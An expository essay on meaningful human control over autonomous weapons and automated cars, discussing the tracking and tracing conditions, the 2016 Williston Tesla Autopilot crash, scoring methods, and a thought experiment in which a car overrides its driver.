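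There is also a large difference between understanding a system and being "in a position to understand" it. A commander who has the weapon's manual on her desk but never opens it is in a position to understand the weapon. If the condition requires only that, she satisfies it and can fairly be blamed after an accident for not having read the manual. This weaker reading suits the aim of finding someone to blame, but she won't prevent the accident. A stronger reading, on which she must actually understand the weapon, better suits the aim of prevention. Elsewhere Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come much closer to the stronger reading when they say that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent unwanted outcomes.

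### How close to the attack must a person decide?

If responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, a person who acts long before an attack might control it, but many opponents of autonomous weapons disagree. Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that states and individuals have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that force morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". He bases the duty on the rights to life and due process. Article 36 made a related demand for meaningful human control over individual attacks, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

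Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this as the view that someone must take a "near-time decision" before each attack. The phrase comes from the full title of *Banning Autonomous Killing*, a chapter by the lawyer O'Connell, who argues that a human being must decide at the moment of the lethal impact or very close to it. She thinks time is the critical issue, because few people would say anyone is still meaningfully involved when a computer kills using a program written months or years before. Asaro's principle concerns judging each case rather than timing, but it has a similar effect, since nobody can judge a particular killing before knowing who is there.

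Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, replies that this debate pays too much attention to the weapon and too little to the planning that surrounds it. NATO's procedure has six phases, in which staff analyse the commander's goals, select and check targets, consider which weapons are suitable, assign them, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the results. The most important decision comes in the fifth phase, at the last point when anyone can influence the violent effects. For a sniper, this is when he pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, it is the last moment they can redirect it. For an aircraft that searches an area for tanks and attacks them by itself, it is the launch.

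Whoever takes this decision must consider the situation, how the weapon will probably behave, what might change before it strikes, how good the intelligence is and what the law and the orders require. If they are not convinced that the effects will be lawful, they must postpone, cancel or further limit the attack. A weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer might be acceptable for twenty minutes over an empty desert but not beside a building site. Roorda argues that under the law of war, the lawfulness of an attack depends on its effects, and the weapon itself does not have to recognise civilians. He concludes that meaningful human control seems "redundant to existing legal norms".

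Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control need not be close to the effects in time or space, and that rules and procedures help to create responsibility by giving people recognised duties. But they doubt that current procedures are enough, because someone with an official duty to understand a weapon may still not understand it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its monitors are trained. People who depend on computers for their decisions may also feel less responsible for the results. A commander could follow the whole procedure and still fail both parts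 of the tracing condition.

This is a good objection to relying on procedures alone, but Roorda claimed less than they imply. He wrote that such weapons may be lawful "in many situations", and that commanders should know reasonably well how a weapon would respond. He also noted that, paradoxically, a commander may want to restrict a weapon more if it is more sophisticated, because she cannot foresee what it will do. They still disagree largely about whether armies can train people well enough.

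Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics that the robots of 2018 could not make the distinctions that the law of war requires. A robot that started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. They leave open the possibility that better weapons could be under such control in more restricted uses. This does not fully answer Asaro, whose principle concerns the person who dies as well as the person who is responsible. A commander may be fully answerable for a weapon she launched yesterday even though nobody has considered whether the particular man it kills today should die.

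Being close to an attack does not guarantee an informed decision either. A case study published by the ICRC (2018) looks at the operator's role when a manned F-16 carries GPS-guided bombs to a military compound. These bombs fly to coordinates, so a pilot who cannot see the compound may release one shortly before impact and depend entirely on what others concluded earlier about who is inside.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think that requiring human control only at the planning stage, a position they associate with the Netherlands, is too permissive. They also criticize most definitions for applying one formula to every weapon and every use. The tracking and tracing conditions partly avoid this problem because they set no fixed distance or time, but someone then has to judge each case.

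### Under control and still wrong

Suppose a commander knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of war but uses it anyway, because an unlawful attack will give her an advantage. The attack succeeds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this case satisfies the tracing condition, because she understands both the weapon and her own responsibility. They hold that it also satisfies the tracking condition, because the weapon responds to her reasons, though they are bad ones, and to the features of the battlefield that she wants it to respond to.

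The attack is a crime committed under meaningful human control. Few people would want a standard of responsibility to give a different result, because the commander could then claim that the weapon had been out of control. On the 2018 account, meaningful human control is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable. A treaty that required only meaningful human control would not prohibit this attack, though the existing law of war does.

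### Comparison with causal control

The following table sets meaningful human control beside the causal control of engineering and traffic psychology.

| | Causal control | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a controller | A person or a program | Only human beings, among them users, designers and legislators |
| What the system must respond to | The controller's inputs, manoeuvres or plans | The relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and the facts that bear on them |
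| How near the controller must be | Near enough for an input to take effect in time, which for steering means fractions of a second | No fixed limit, if someone understands the system and her responsibility for it |
| What counts as the system | The vehicle, or the vehicle and its driver together | The machine with its users, makers, surroundings and rules |
| Whether a value judgement is built in | No, although engineers need one to decide how much error is acceptable | Yes, about which reasons and which people are relevant, and how much response is enough |

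Tracking is a kind of covariation, in which one thing changes when another does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare it to the mercury in a thermometer, and the cruise controller on the A28 behaves in the same way. If the driver had set 90 km/h instead of 100, the car would have gone at 90. Calling one notion in the table causal and the other moral would therefore be misleading, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven encourage this when they contrast "causal control" with the "rational control" that grounds responsibility.

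The difference is in what the behaviour responds to. The cruise controller responds only to the set speed, not to the driver's reason to slow down when there is ice beyond the next bend. A car that detected the ice and slowed down would respond to that reason through sensors and feedback loops that an engineer could describe completely. Engineers could test for tracking much as they test a controller, by changing one thing and watching what happens.

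A full test would have to vary people's reasons as well as the facts. For example, a commander might launch a weapon programmed to attack any vehicle on a certain road, then learn that refugees are using the road and no longer have any reason to attack vehicles there. If she cannot reach the weapon and it cannot recognise refugees, it will still respond accurately to vehicles but no longer to her reasons.

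Tracing has no equally close counterpart in engineering. In Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, the supervisor is expected to learn how the machine behaves, which resembles the requirement that someone understand the system, but she is not expected to know that other people may blame her.

### Whose reasons, and which?

The tracking condition refers to relevant reasons and relevant people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons come from humans, and leave which reasons and which people are relevant to be decided case by case. They think a self-driving car should always follow the public authority's traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions among road users, but perhaps not a driver's private interpretation of the rules. A care robot should respond more to a patient's distress than a shop robot does to a customer's. They admit that such choices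 depend on values, so two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

That may be unavoidable in a moral standard. The more serious problem is that the account seems to use "relevant" in two ways. A driver who thinks that the speed limit outside a school does not apply in the holidays has a private interpretation of the rules, and her car can remain under meaningful human control without following it. The commander who orders the unlawful attack also rejects the rules, yet her reasons count as relevant. If they count because she deployed the weapon, the driver's reasons should count too, since she deployed the car. If the commander's reasons count because she is obviously responsible, the argument is circular, since the condition is supposed to help explain responsibility but could not be applied without already knowing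 who is responsible.

Veluwenkamp traces the difficulty to the word "reasons". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, typically a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. In his example, Alida's motivating reason for taking an umbrella to work is her belief that it will rain, together with her desire not to get wet. If it doesn't rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella, although she thinks she does.

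Veluwenkamp finds that later researchers have usually had motivating reasons in mind. Simeon Calvert and colleagues use "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain behaviour. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange intentions, plans and values on a scale by how closely they relate to a system's behaviour. A car's right turn might respond to the driver's intention to leave the motorway or, further up the scale, to her plan to get home and go to bed early. Veluwenkamp finds the scale useful, but points out that intentions and plans are not themselves normative reasons, and that a person can be mistaken at any point on the scale.

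He argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons because Fischer and Ravizza's theory, on which it is based, does. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her. If responding to these were enough, she would have guidance control. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory she lacks it, because she fails to respond to the facts that count against taking the drug, such as the better life she would have without it. A system that follows people's intentions, however mistaken they are, would therefore lack the responsiveness to normative reasons that made guidance control attractive as a model.

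One reply is that a person's normative reasons always depend on her motivations. Veluwenkamp answers that many philosophers who hold this view mean the motivations she would have under ideal conditions, so a system that tracked her actual intentions would still be tracking the wrong thing. Those who mean her actual motivations can reject his conclusion, but they have to accept that a thoroughly bad person may have no reason to behave better.

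The proposal is also difficult to implement because engineers cannot measure normative reasons. They can find out what a driver intends by watching the indicator and the wheel, but they can only build in what somebody believes the normative reasons to be. In practice, a requirement to track normative reasons would give more weight to the beliefs of engineers and regulators and less to those of users. That might well make cars safer, but it would not remove the risk of mistakes.

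Veluwenkamp then argues that normative reasons make it harder to say whose reasons a system responds to. Some reasons belong to particular people. For example, I have a reason to visit my mother because she is mine. Classical utilitarians believe that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, so a fact that gives one person a reason to promote happiness gives everyone the same reason. If they are right, the operator's moral reasons are also the designer's. Even if a car responded perfectly to all of them, we could not tell from this which of the two is responsible when it hurts someone.

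A utilitarian could reply that the operator and the designer can respond to the same reason in different ways. The danger to a pedestrian gives the operator a reason to brake and the designer a reason to improve the software. This helps divide their duties, but it depends on what each of them knew and could do, which is closer to the tracing condition than to tracking.

Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but they would then need a new justification, since guidance control would no longer provide one. Or they could stop using tracking to decide who is responsible. He prefers this last option, in which tracking concerns only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone determines who is responsible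 for the result.

His solution changes the conclusion about the commander. The law of war and the lives of civilians gave her normative reasons not to attack, and her weapon did not respond to those reasons, so it fails the tracking condition. If both conditions are necessary, her attack was not under meaningful human control. But she is still fully responsible for it, because she understood the weapon and her own position. Tracking would then be a requirement of good design, and a person could be responsible for a machine that failed it.

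## The 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car was steering and holding its speed by itself. The driver, who was alone in the car, died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the drive from data stored in the car and published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

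### The drive and the collision

The driver, a 40-year-old man who had bought the car new the year before, left a job in Cedar Key at 3:55 pm to travel to his next one in North Carolina. The drive lasted 41 minutes, and for 37 of them he used Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of driver-assistance features. One feature held the speed he had set and kept a distance from any car in front, and another, Autosteer, kept the car in its lane. Together they formed a level 2 system, so he had to watch the road throughout.

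The car checked whether the driver was paying attention by measuring the force on the steering wheel. It detected his hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time that Autopilot was on. If it detected no hands for long enough, it displayed "Hold Steering Wheel", then sounded a chime, then a louder one. If the driver ignored every warning, the car would eventually stop in its lane. He got the written warning seven times and the first chime six times, but never the second. The longest he went between warnings without a hand on the wheel was nearly six minutes.

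The highway, US-27A, has two lanes in each direction and a wide median, but traffic can cross it from side roads and private driveways. About six minutes before the crash, the driver slowed almost to a stop and briefly took over from the automation. He then switched Autosteer back on. At 4:34 pm he raised the cruising speed to 74 mph (119 km/h), 9 mph above the limit. He gave the car no further input in the 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash.

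A lorry coming the other way turned left across the Tesla's lanes, although the lorry driver had a duty to give way. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the sun was high behind the car. The car came over a rise about 345 metres before the junction, which gave the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Neither the Tesla's driver nor its software braked. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph, lost its roof as it passed underneath and travelled about 280 metres further.

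The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. Investigators could not establish why he was inattentive. They found no alcohol or drugs in his blood and no sign of fatigue, and his phone records showed no calls or texts near the time of the crash.

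The NTSB determines "probable cause" to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. The Florida police cited the lorry driver for a non-criminal traffic violation. Neither the NTSB's finding nor the citation settles whether anyone was morally responsible for what the car did.

### The driver could have braked

Investigators found nothing wrong with the car's steering or brakes. When they operated the brakes after the crash, all of them gripped and released as they should. A push on the pedal would therefore have slowed the car, and a rough calculation suggests that there was room to stop. At 74 mph a car covers 33 metres per second. If a driver takes two seconds to react and then brakes hard, losing 7 metres per second of speed every second, he needs

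$$33 \times 2 + \frac{33^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 66 + 78 = 144 \text{ metres},$$

which is less than half of the 345 metres from the rise to the junction. He would have had to notice the danger about 4.4 seconds before the impact. He did not have the full 10.4 seconds for this, because a witness saw the Tesla come over the rise before the lorry began to turn. Even so, the NTSB concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

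The Tesla driver therefore had causal control. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, write that he was not in operational control, because he was doing nothing that moved the car. They are describing who was exercising control at that moment, which was the software. Both descriptions are correct, because the driver could have steered and braked but did neither.

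The driver also had some control at Michon's higher levels, since he had picked the route and speed. On the loose definition Mecacci and Santoni de Sio drew from Michon, he was in control of the car when it hit the trailer, because it was still heading for North Carolina at the speed he had chosen.

Calvert and colleagues point out that nothing seems to be missing when one looks only at operational control, because the software has it until the driver takes it back, whether or not he is ready. They use the two conditions of meaningful human control to find what went wrong.

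### What the car responded to

Two of the driver's reasons matter for the tracking condition. He wanted the car to steer for him, and presumably he also wanted to arrive alive. The car served the first wish well but not the second, because it did not respond to the lorry, the fact that mattered most to him. It held 74 mph and kept straight on, as it would have done if the lorry had not been there.

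Calvert and colleagues mention an impaired sensor as the apparent cause, but the NTSB found that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, found no defect. It asked a dozen manufacturers about their automatic emergency brakes, and none had designed the brakes on models up to 2016 to stop for crossing traffic.

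Calvert and colleagues examine three crashes, including this one, and infer from the missing braking manoeuvre that none of the cars was under meaningful human control. This inference is too hasty. By the same reasoning, hardly any car that crashes would be under meaningful human control, yet they say themselves that an accident need not indicate a loss of control. The 2018 account also allows a reasonable threshold, so a car that missed one lorry in a great many might still satisfy the condition. A better argument for their conclusion is that this car could not reliably respond to crossing traffic, and that its driver could switch on Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic.

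The same software might have satisfied the condition on a motorway, where no traffic crosses. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. The software already classified roads using map data, but it used the classification to cap the car's speed, not to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads. On US-27A the cap was 90 mph and the legal limit was 65. The car therefore responded to the driver's wish to speed and not to the public authority's rule, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should always follow. The NTSB did not list the driver's speed as a cause of the crash.

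The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to keep such systems within the conditions they were designed for. On the 2018 account, these safeguards would improve tracking by limiting where the car drives itself, without changing its sensors.

### Measuring attention

The car also responded poorly to the driver's inattention. It monitored engagement by measuring force on the steering wheel, so a driver could read his phone with one hand resting on the rim and get no warning, while a driver who watched the road with his hands in his lap would get one. The NTSB called steering force a poor stand-in for engagement because driving is mainly a visual task.

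The system also let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for long periods. Above 45 mph, it gave the first warning after one to five minutes, depending on conditions such as whether there was a car in front. Below that speed, it usually gave no warning. Drivers could restart the warning sequence as often as they liked by touching the wheel.

Tesla tightened these rules in September 2016. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after two minutes on an open road and after three behind another vehicle. A driver who received warnings on three occasions lost Autosteer for an hour, or until he restarted the car. The Williston driver, who received six chimes in 37 minutes, would probably have lost Autosteer before he reached the junction. But the system still checked only for hands on the wheel, and a car travelling at 119 km/h on an open road could cover about 4 kilometres before the first warning.

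Other approaches were available or planned by 2017. A United Nations regulation, due to take effect in early 2018, required lane-keeping systems to warn drivers after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to switch off in a controlled way after a minute. Cadillac fitted its 2018 CT6 with an infrared camera on the steering column that tracked the position of the driver's head. Head position is a better indicator of attention than hands on the wheel, but a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

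After Tesla's update, drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019, another Tesla hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot was on at the time, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

### Who understood the car?

The driver is the obvious person to test first against the tracing condition. The NTSB concluded that he either did not know the guidance in the manual or did not heed it. The difference affects how we judge him, because he took a risk knowingly if he understood the warning and ignored it, but may only have been careless if he never read it. He must have known that he was supposed to hold the wheel, since the car had reminded him seven times on that trip, but the reminders did not warn him that the car might not brake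 for a lorry crossing the road.

On the weaker reading of the condition, the driver only had to be in a position to understand the system. In a statement attached to the NTSB's report, board member Christopher Hart gave reasons to doubt that a manual was enough for that. He wrote that very few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget it or test the car's limits. The wording was also ambiguous, because Tesla allowed Autosteer on "highways" and US-27A is arguably a highway. Even a careful reader might have thought he was using Autosteer correctly.

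Hart also criticised the name "Autopilot". Airline pilots know that they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is flying, but the public may think the word means they can stop paying attention. The European Transport Safety Council noted in *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* that Germany's transport minister had also criticised the name. It is unknown whether the name influenced this driver. The NTSB found that he relied too much on the automation and did not understand its limits, but it did not trace his mistake to the name.

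Tesla's engineers knew much more than the driver. The company had advised drivers to keep to limited-access roads, which the NTSB took as proof that Tesla understood the idea of an operational design domain. Calvert and colleagues accept that designers of such cars know the limits of their systems, but doubt that they fully see themselves as possible targets of blame, because many companies use disclaimers to shield themselves from legal and moral consequences. The driver should have realised that others might blame him, but he probably overestimated the car and his own ability to supervise it. Understanding and responsibility were thus split between the engineers and the driver, much as they were between the programmers and commanders in the 2018 account.

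Calvert and colleagues call the result a gap in control. The car depends on the driver to step in when it cannot handle a situation, but the driver cannot reliably do so. They cite research showing that people become less aware of their surroundings when they only have to monitor a machine. They argue that telling someone to be in control does not mean that the person is, or can be, in control.

Calvert and colleagues' evidence about the designers is weak, however. A company that writes a disclaimer evidently expects that someone may blame it. If tracing requires only that a person is in a position to understand that the company may be blamed, somebody at Tesla very probably met the condition. The crash would then be a failure of tracking but would leave no responsibility gap, because there was someone to hold responsible. If tracing requires people who are motivated to prevent harm, Calvert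 and colleagues have a better case, because a company that expects its disclaimers to protect it has less reason to fix the problem.

They also generalise from only three crashes to all automation at levels 1 to 3. They chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how often drivers notice a problem and correct it. At level 3, the driver does not have to monitor the road, so the task differs from the one they say people perform badly.

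Regulators are another possibility. In the United States, manufacturers decided when a new system was ready for sale, and NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles gave no performance guidance specific to level 2. European authorities approve vehicle designs before sale, and Calvert and colleagues suggest that the condition might apply to them too.

### Scoring the tracing condition

Judgements like these are hard to compare from one car to the next. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, therefore proposed a scoring method, the evaluation cascade, meant mainly for policymakers and engineers. It breaks the tracing condition into four aspects, each scored from 0 to 5:

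- whether someone exerts operational control
- how far a human being is involved
- how well that person understands the system and can use it
- how well that person understands their moral responsibility for it.

The assessors score everyone who might count as a controller on each aspect and keep the highest score for each. They then work down the list of aspects, capping each score at the one before it. The last score is the final result.

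In an example with a dual-mode vehicle, the highest scores are 5 for operational control, 4 for involvement, 2 for understanding and 2 for awareness of responsibility. Each score is capped at the one before it, so the car scores 2 out of 5. Somebody or something is clearly operating the car, but nobody has more than a modest grasp of what it can do or of their own responsibility for it.

In this example, the automated driving system gets the high scores for the first two aspects. If only people could score points for operational control, a driverless car would score 0 on the first aspect, and the cap would keep its final score at 0 however well its engineers understood it. The 2018 account allows for meaningful human control without a driver, so the method has to count what the software does at this step.

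A more serious difficulty appears when understanding and responsibility belong to different people. Suppose an engineer knows the car perfectly but thinks that accidents are the driver's problem. The driver fully accepts responsibility and has almost no idea what the car can do. With invented scores, the table looks like this:

| Aspect | Engineer | Driver | Highest | After the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
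| Operational control | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Human involvement | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding of the system | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Awareness of responsibility | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The car gets full marks, although the 2018 account finds a gap here, because no single person has both kinds of understanding. The error comes from the order of the steps. The cascade first takes the best score for each aspect and then the lowest of the results. For the last two aspects this gives

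$$\min\bigl(\max(5,1),\ \max(1,5)\bigr) = 5.$$

The 2018 condition requires the reverse order. Assessors would first take each person's lower score, because a person is only as suitable as their weaker side, and then look for the best person:

$$\max\bigl(\min(5,1),\ \min(1,5)\bigr) = 1.$$

The cascade can miss a gap but cannot report a false one, because the second result can never be higher than the first. Assessors can avoid the problem by requiring the scores for understanding and awareness to come from the same person. Calvert and colleagues in effect do this in their paper on the three crashes. They test first the drivers and then the designers against both parts of the tracing condition, and find that neither group passes both.

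The cascade also leaves out tracking. If one Tesla engineer had understood Autopilot completely and accepted full responsibility for it, the car could have scored 5 on the cascade and still driven under the lorry.

### Can more automation mean more human control?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think meaningful human control can increase even as humans drive less. Engineers, road authorities and legislators can build their reasons into software, signs and rules before anyone sets off. If a car responds well to these reasons, people may control it in the moral sense even if nobody in it is driving.

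An imaginary level 4 car on the road where the Tesla crashed would recognise crossing traffic, keep to the speed limit and stop safely when it met something it could not handle. The man inside could sleep. He would have less causal control than the Tesla driver had, and perhaps none over the steering and brakes. But the car would brake for the lorry, as he would want, and follow the traffic authority's rules. He would not have to supervise a machine he did not understand. Responsibility would fall mainly on the car's designers, who also know most about it. Calvert and colleagues accordingly list the designers as the people who might have meaningful human control at levels 4 and 5.

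The comparison assumes that the second car can do all this. It also assumes that the designers foresaw the situations that matter, since a sleeping passenger cannot make up for what they missed, and that someone at the company understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. If a company sold such a car with a disclaimer making the passenger liable, it would recreate the Williston problem, and the passenger could do even less about it than the Tesla driver could.

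Raising the level of automation does not always help. A driver who does everything herself at level 0 may be clear that she is in control. At level 2 she can lose that clarity, even though the car still cannot manage without her. Some of the researchers whom Calvert and colleagues cite conclude that designers should always keep drivers physically involved in driving. Others would skip the levels at which a driver must respond immediately. The first proposal means less automation and the second means more, but both would rule out selling a car that steers itself for 37 minutes and relies on the driver to notice the lorry.

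## Lucy and John: two examples of a car that overrules its driver

The Tesla at Williston held the speed its driver had set but did not act on his wish to arrive alive. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio invented two drivers, Lucy and John, whose cars would rank such wishes differently. Each is on the way home in a dual-mode vehicle on the same winter night.

Lucy distrusts technology, so she drives through dense fog with the automation off. Near a dark alley, the car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a smoking wreck that she has not seen. Once past it, she pulls over to find out what happened.

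John is listening to jazz while the automation drives. His car steers slowly round the wreck and then starts to pull over. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he has worked late and doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. A warning appears, the steering wheel spins loose and the pedals stop working. The car parks with its hazard lights on and places an emergency call. A voice tells him to put on his safety vest, get out and help, and he gets out.

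### The proximity scale

Both examples use a ranking of human reasons by how closely they bear on what the car does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this ranking the proximity scale and based it on philosophical work on human action. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three kinds of intention. A person may open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to see a film tonight without having done anything about it yet. These intentions differ in how close they are to an action. Anscombe thought that intentions mainly help us make sense of what someone does, and that physical explanations better identify the causes.

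Michael Bratman argued that intentions about the future are usually parts of larger plans. On his account, people are slow to reconsider these plans, and the plans coordinate a person's later choices with each other and with other people's choices. Alfred Mele, summarising Bratman, called intentions for the present "proximal" and intentions for later "distal". Joseph Raz had already suggested that rules and norms are also reasons for action, because they structure people's nearer intentions much as plans do.

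Michon's levels fit on the same line, with steering and braking at the near end and the plan for the trip further out. Laws and a society's values are more distant than any of the levels Michon described. Drivers typically hold the nearer reasons and governments the more distant ones. A person can hold a distant reason without holding any of the nearer ones that serve it. For example, someone on a train may intend to be in town by nine but have no intentions about the train's speed.

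A reason's place on the scale depends on time and on how general or complex the reason is. Only its position relative to other reasons matters. An engineer on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater waits about 14 minutes for it to respond, but her intention is still the nearest reason because no other reason comes between it and the turn. Time and generality usually go together, but not always. A driver may have planned for ten years to retire to the coast, and the parking rule that delays her there may be a week old. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not say which factor decides the order in such cases.

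### The two rules

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale in a simple algorithm, which an engineer with better technology than today's could build into a car:

1. Respond to a nearer reason if, and only if, it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Of the reasons that pass the first rule, respond to the nearest.

At the wreck, the algorithm works through each driver's reasons as follows.

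| Driver | Reason, nearest first | Conflict with a more distant reason? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | Keep straight on | Yes, with her plan to get home safely | Fails rule 1 |
| Lucy | Get home safely | No | The car swerves |
| John | Press the accelerator | Yes, with the duty to help | Fails rule 1 |
| John | Go home without stopping | Yes, with the duty to help | Fails rule 1 |
| John | The duty to help | No | The car stops |

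Earlier in the evening, Lucy's wish to drive manually satisfied the first rule. If the government had banned manual driving as unsafe, the ban would have been a more distant reason, and the car would not have let her take the wheel.

Lucy sees no conflict between driving straight on and getting home safely because she doesn't know about the wreck. The car has to detect the wreck, recognise that it threatens her plan and find a manoeuvre that serves the plan better. The two rules only select a reason, so other software has to do all of this. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio expect the objection that no machine understands reasons well enough. They answer that the whole sociotechnical system has to respond to reasons, and that people or well-designed equipment can do part of this. For example, a road authority could send every nearby car a warning about the wreck.

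### When the driver needs to break the speed limit

Suppose a woman is driving at 80 km/h, the speed limit. A lorry with failed brakes is 20 metres behind her, doing 90 km/h. It gains 2.8 metres on her every second, so it will hit her in about 7 seconds. There is no hard shoulder, but the road widens a few hundred metres ahead and she could move aside there, so she presses the accelerator.

Lucy's intention to speed up conflicts with the speed limit, so it fails the first rule. Her plan to get home safely fails it too, because she can now carry it out only by speeding. The limit does not conflict with any more distant reason. The car therefore stays at 80 km/h, and the lorry hits it.

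A defender could add the protection of human life to the scale, as a reason more distant than any traffic law. The speed limit would then fail the first rule. The woman's intention would still fail because it conflicts with the limit, but the car would speed up in response to the value of life. That is the right outcome, but it is right because of what the value protects, not because the value is distant. Other distant reasons matter much less. For example, a town might ban horns at night, with no exceptions, and a driver there might want to warn a child in the road. The ban is older and more general than her intention, so the algorithm would silence the horn unless someone had thought to put the child's life above the ban.

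The scale measures time and generality, not moral weight. If the order were reversed, so that the car always gave priority to the nearest reason, it would let the woman escape from the lorry, but it would also let Lucy drive into the wreck. No ranking by distance alone gives the right answer in both cases.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the two rules only as an example. They say that these rules favour safety over individual freedom, that other policies could give users more control, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks they are recommending cars that make people help at accidents. However, they introduced the scale because engineers who pick "relevant" reasons without a framework may choose arbitrarily. The scale helps engineers list the reasons and see who holds them, but it does not help them decide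 which ones a car should track.

### Is John in control?

Lucy would probably approve of her car's action, since it did what she would have done if she had seen the wreck. John knew all he needed to know, and his car still overrode his decision.

John's car is arguably under human control. People created the duty to help, and the car's behaviour depends on it. If parliament repealed the duty and the engineers updated the software, the car would let him drive on. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that a company, a society or a state can have meaningful human control. On Veluwenkamp's reading of the tracking condition, the car even responds to a reason of John's own, because the victims' need is a normative reason for him to stop, whether or not he wants to. The alcohol interlock is a milder, existing example. It keeps a car from starting when the driver's breath contains too much alcohol, and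 few people would say that such a car is out of human control.

The first argument against is that a law on rescue typically requires people to help and sets a punishment if they don't, but doesn't order cars to disable their pedals. Under such a law, John can judge for himself whether he has an excuse, such as a sick child on the back seat, and a court can consider it later. In the story, somebody at the manufacturer must have decided to disable the pedals, and nothing suggests that the software allows for excuses. John is therefore subject to the engineers' interpretation of the law as well as to the law itself.

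If a van hits John in the fog as he walks to the wreck, he can fairly say that he did not choose to be there. The tracing condition requires someone who knows that the car can put a person in that position and accepts responsibility for it, and the story mentions no such person. Lucy's case raises the same question less dramatically. If her car mistakes a cloud of steam for a wreck and swerves into a ditch, blaming her would be unfair.

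John also loses something as an agent, because the mechanism that stopped the car was not his own. He therefore lacked guidance control and deserves no credit for stopping. He may deserve some for getting out, since the car cannot lift him from his seat, although the story describes him as having no choice. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio invite this objection when they count people among the elements of a driving system and ask that every element respond to reasons as far as possible. An engineer who took this requirement literally could treat John's reluctance as a fault in the system.

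John is controlled, then, by legislators and by the engineers who put their law into software. His car may still be under meaningful human control if one of those people meets the tracing condition. "Human" in the standard means that some people must be in control, not necessarily the driver. The law may give the driver more protection. One clause of the Vienna Convention accepts systems that a driver can override, but John cannot override his car, so it would have to comply with international vehicle regulations instead.

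### A first calculation

An engineer cannot program a car to respond to the relevant reasons until someone decides how to measure a response. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, made an early attempt with a simulated level 4 car that comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way city street. They score meaningful human control (MHC) as a sum:

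$$\text{MHC} = \underbrace{R_{\text{safe}} + R_{\text{dur}}}_{\text{tracking}} + \underbrace{Kn \cdot Cap}_{\text{tracing}}$$

*R*<sub>safe</sub> stands for the wish to avoid an accident or a feeling of danger. It lies between 0 and 1, rises with the car's distance from the cyclist and the centre line, and falls with speed. *R*<sub>dur</sub> measures how well the car satisfies the driver's wish for a short trip, so it falls while the car waits. *Kn* is knowledge, which starts at 0.4 and approaches 1 as the car meets more cyclists. *Cap* is capacity, which depends on the share of overtakings that went badly. If 10% went badly, capacity is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.9.

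The car overtakes as soon as

$$2 \cdot Kn \cdot Cap \cdot R_{\text{safe}} > R_{\text{dur}}.$$

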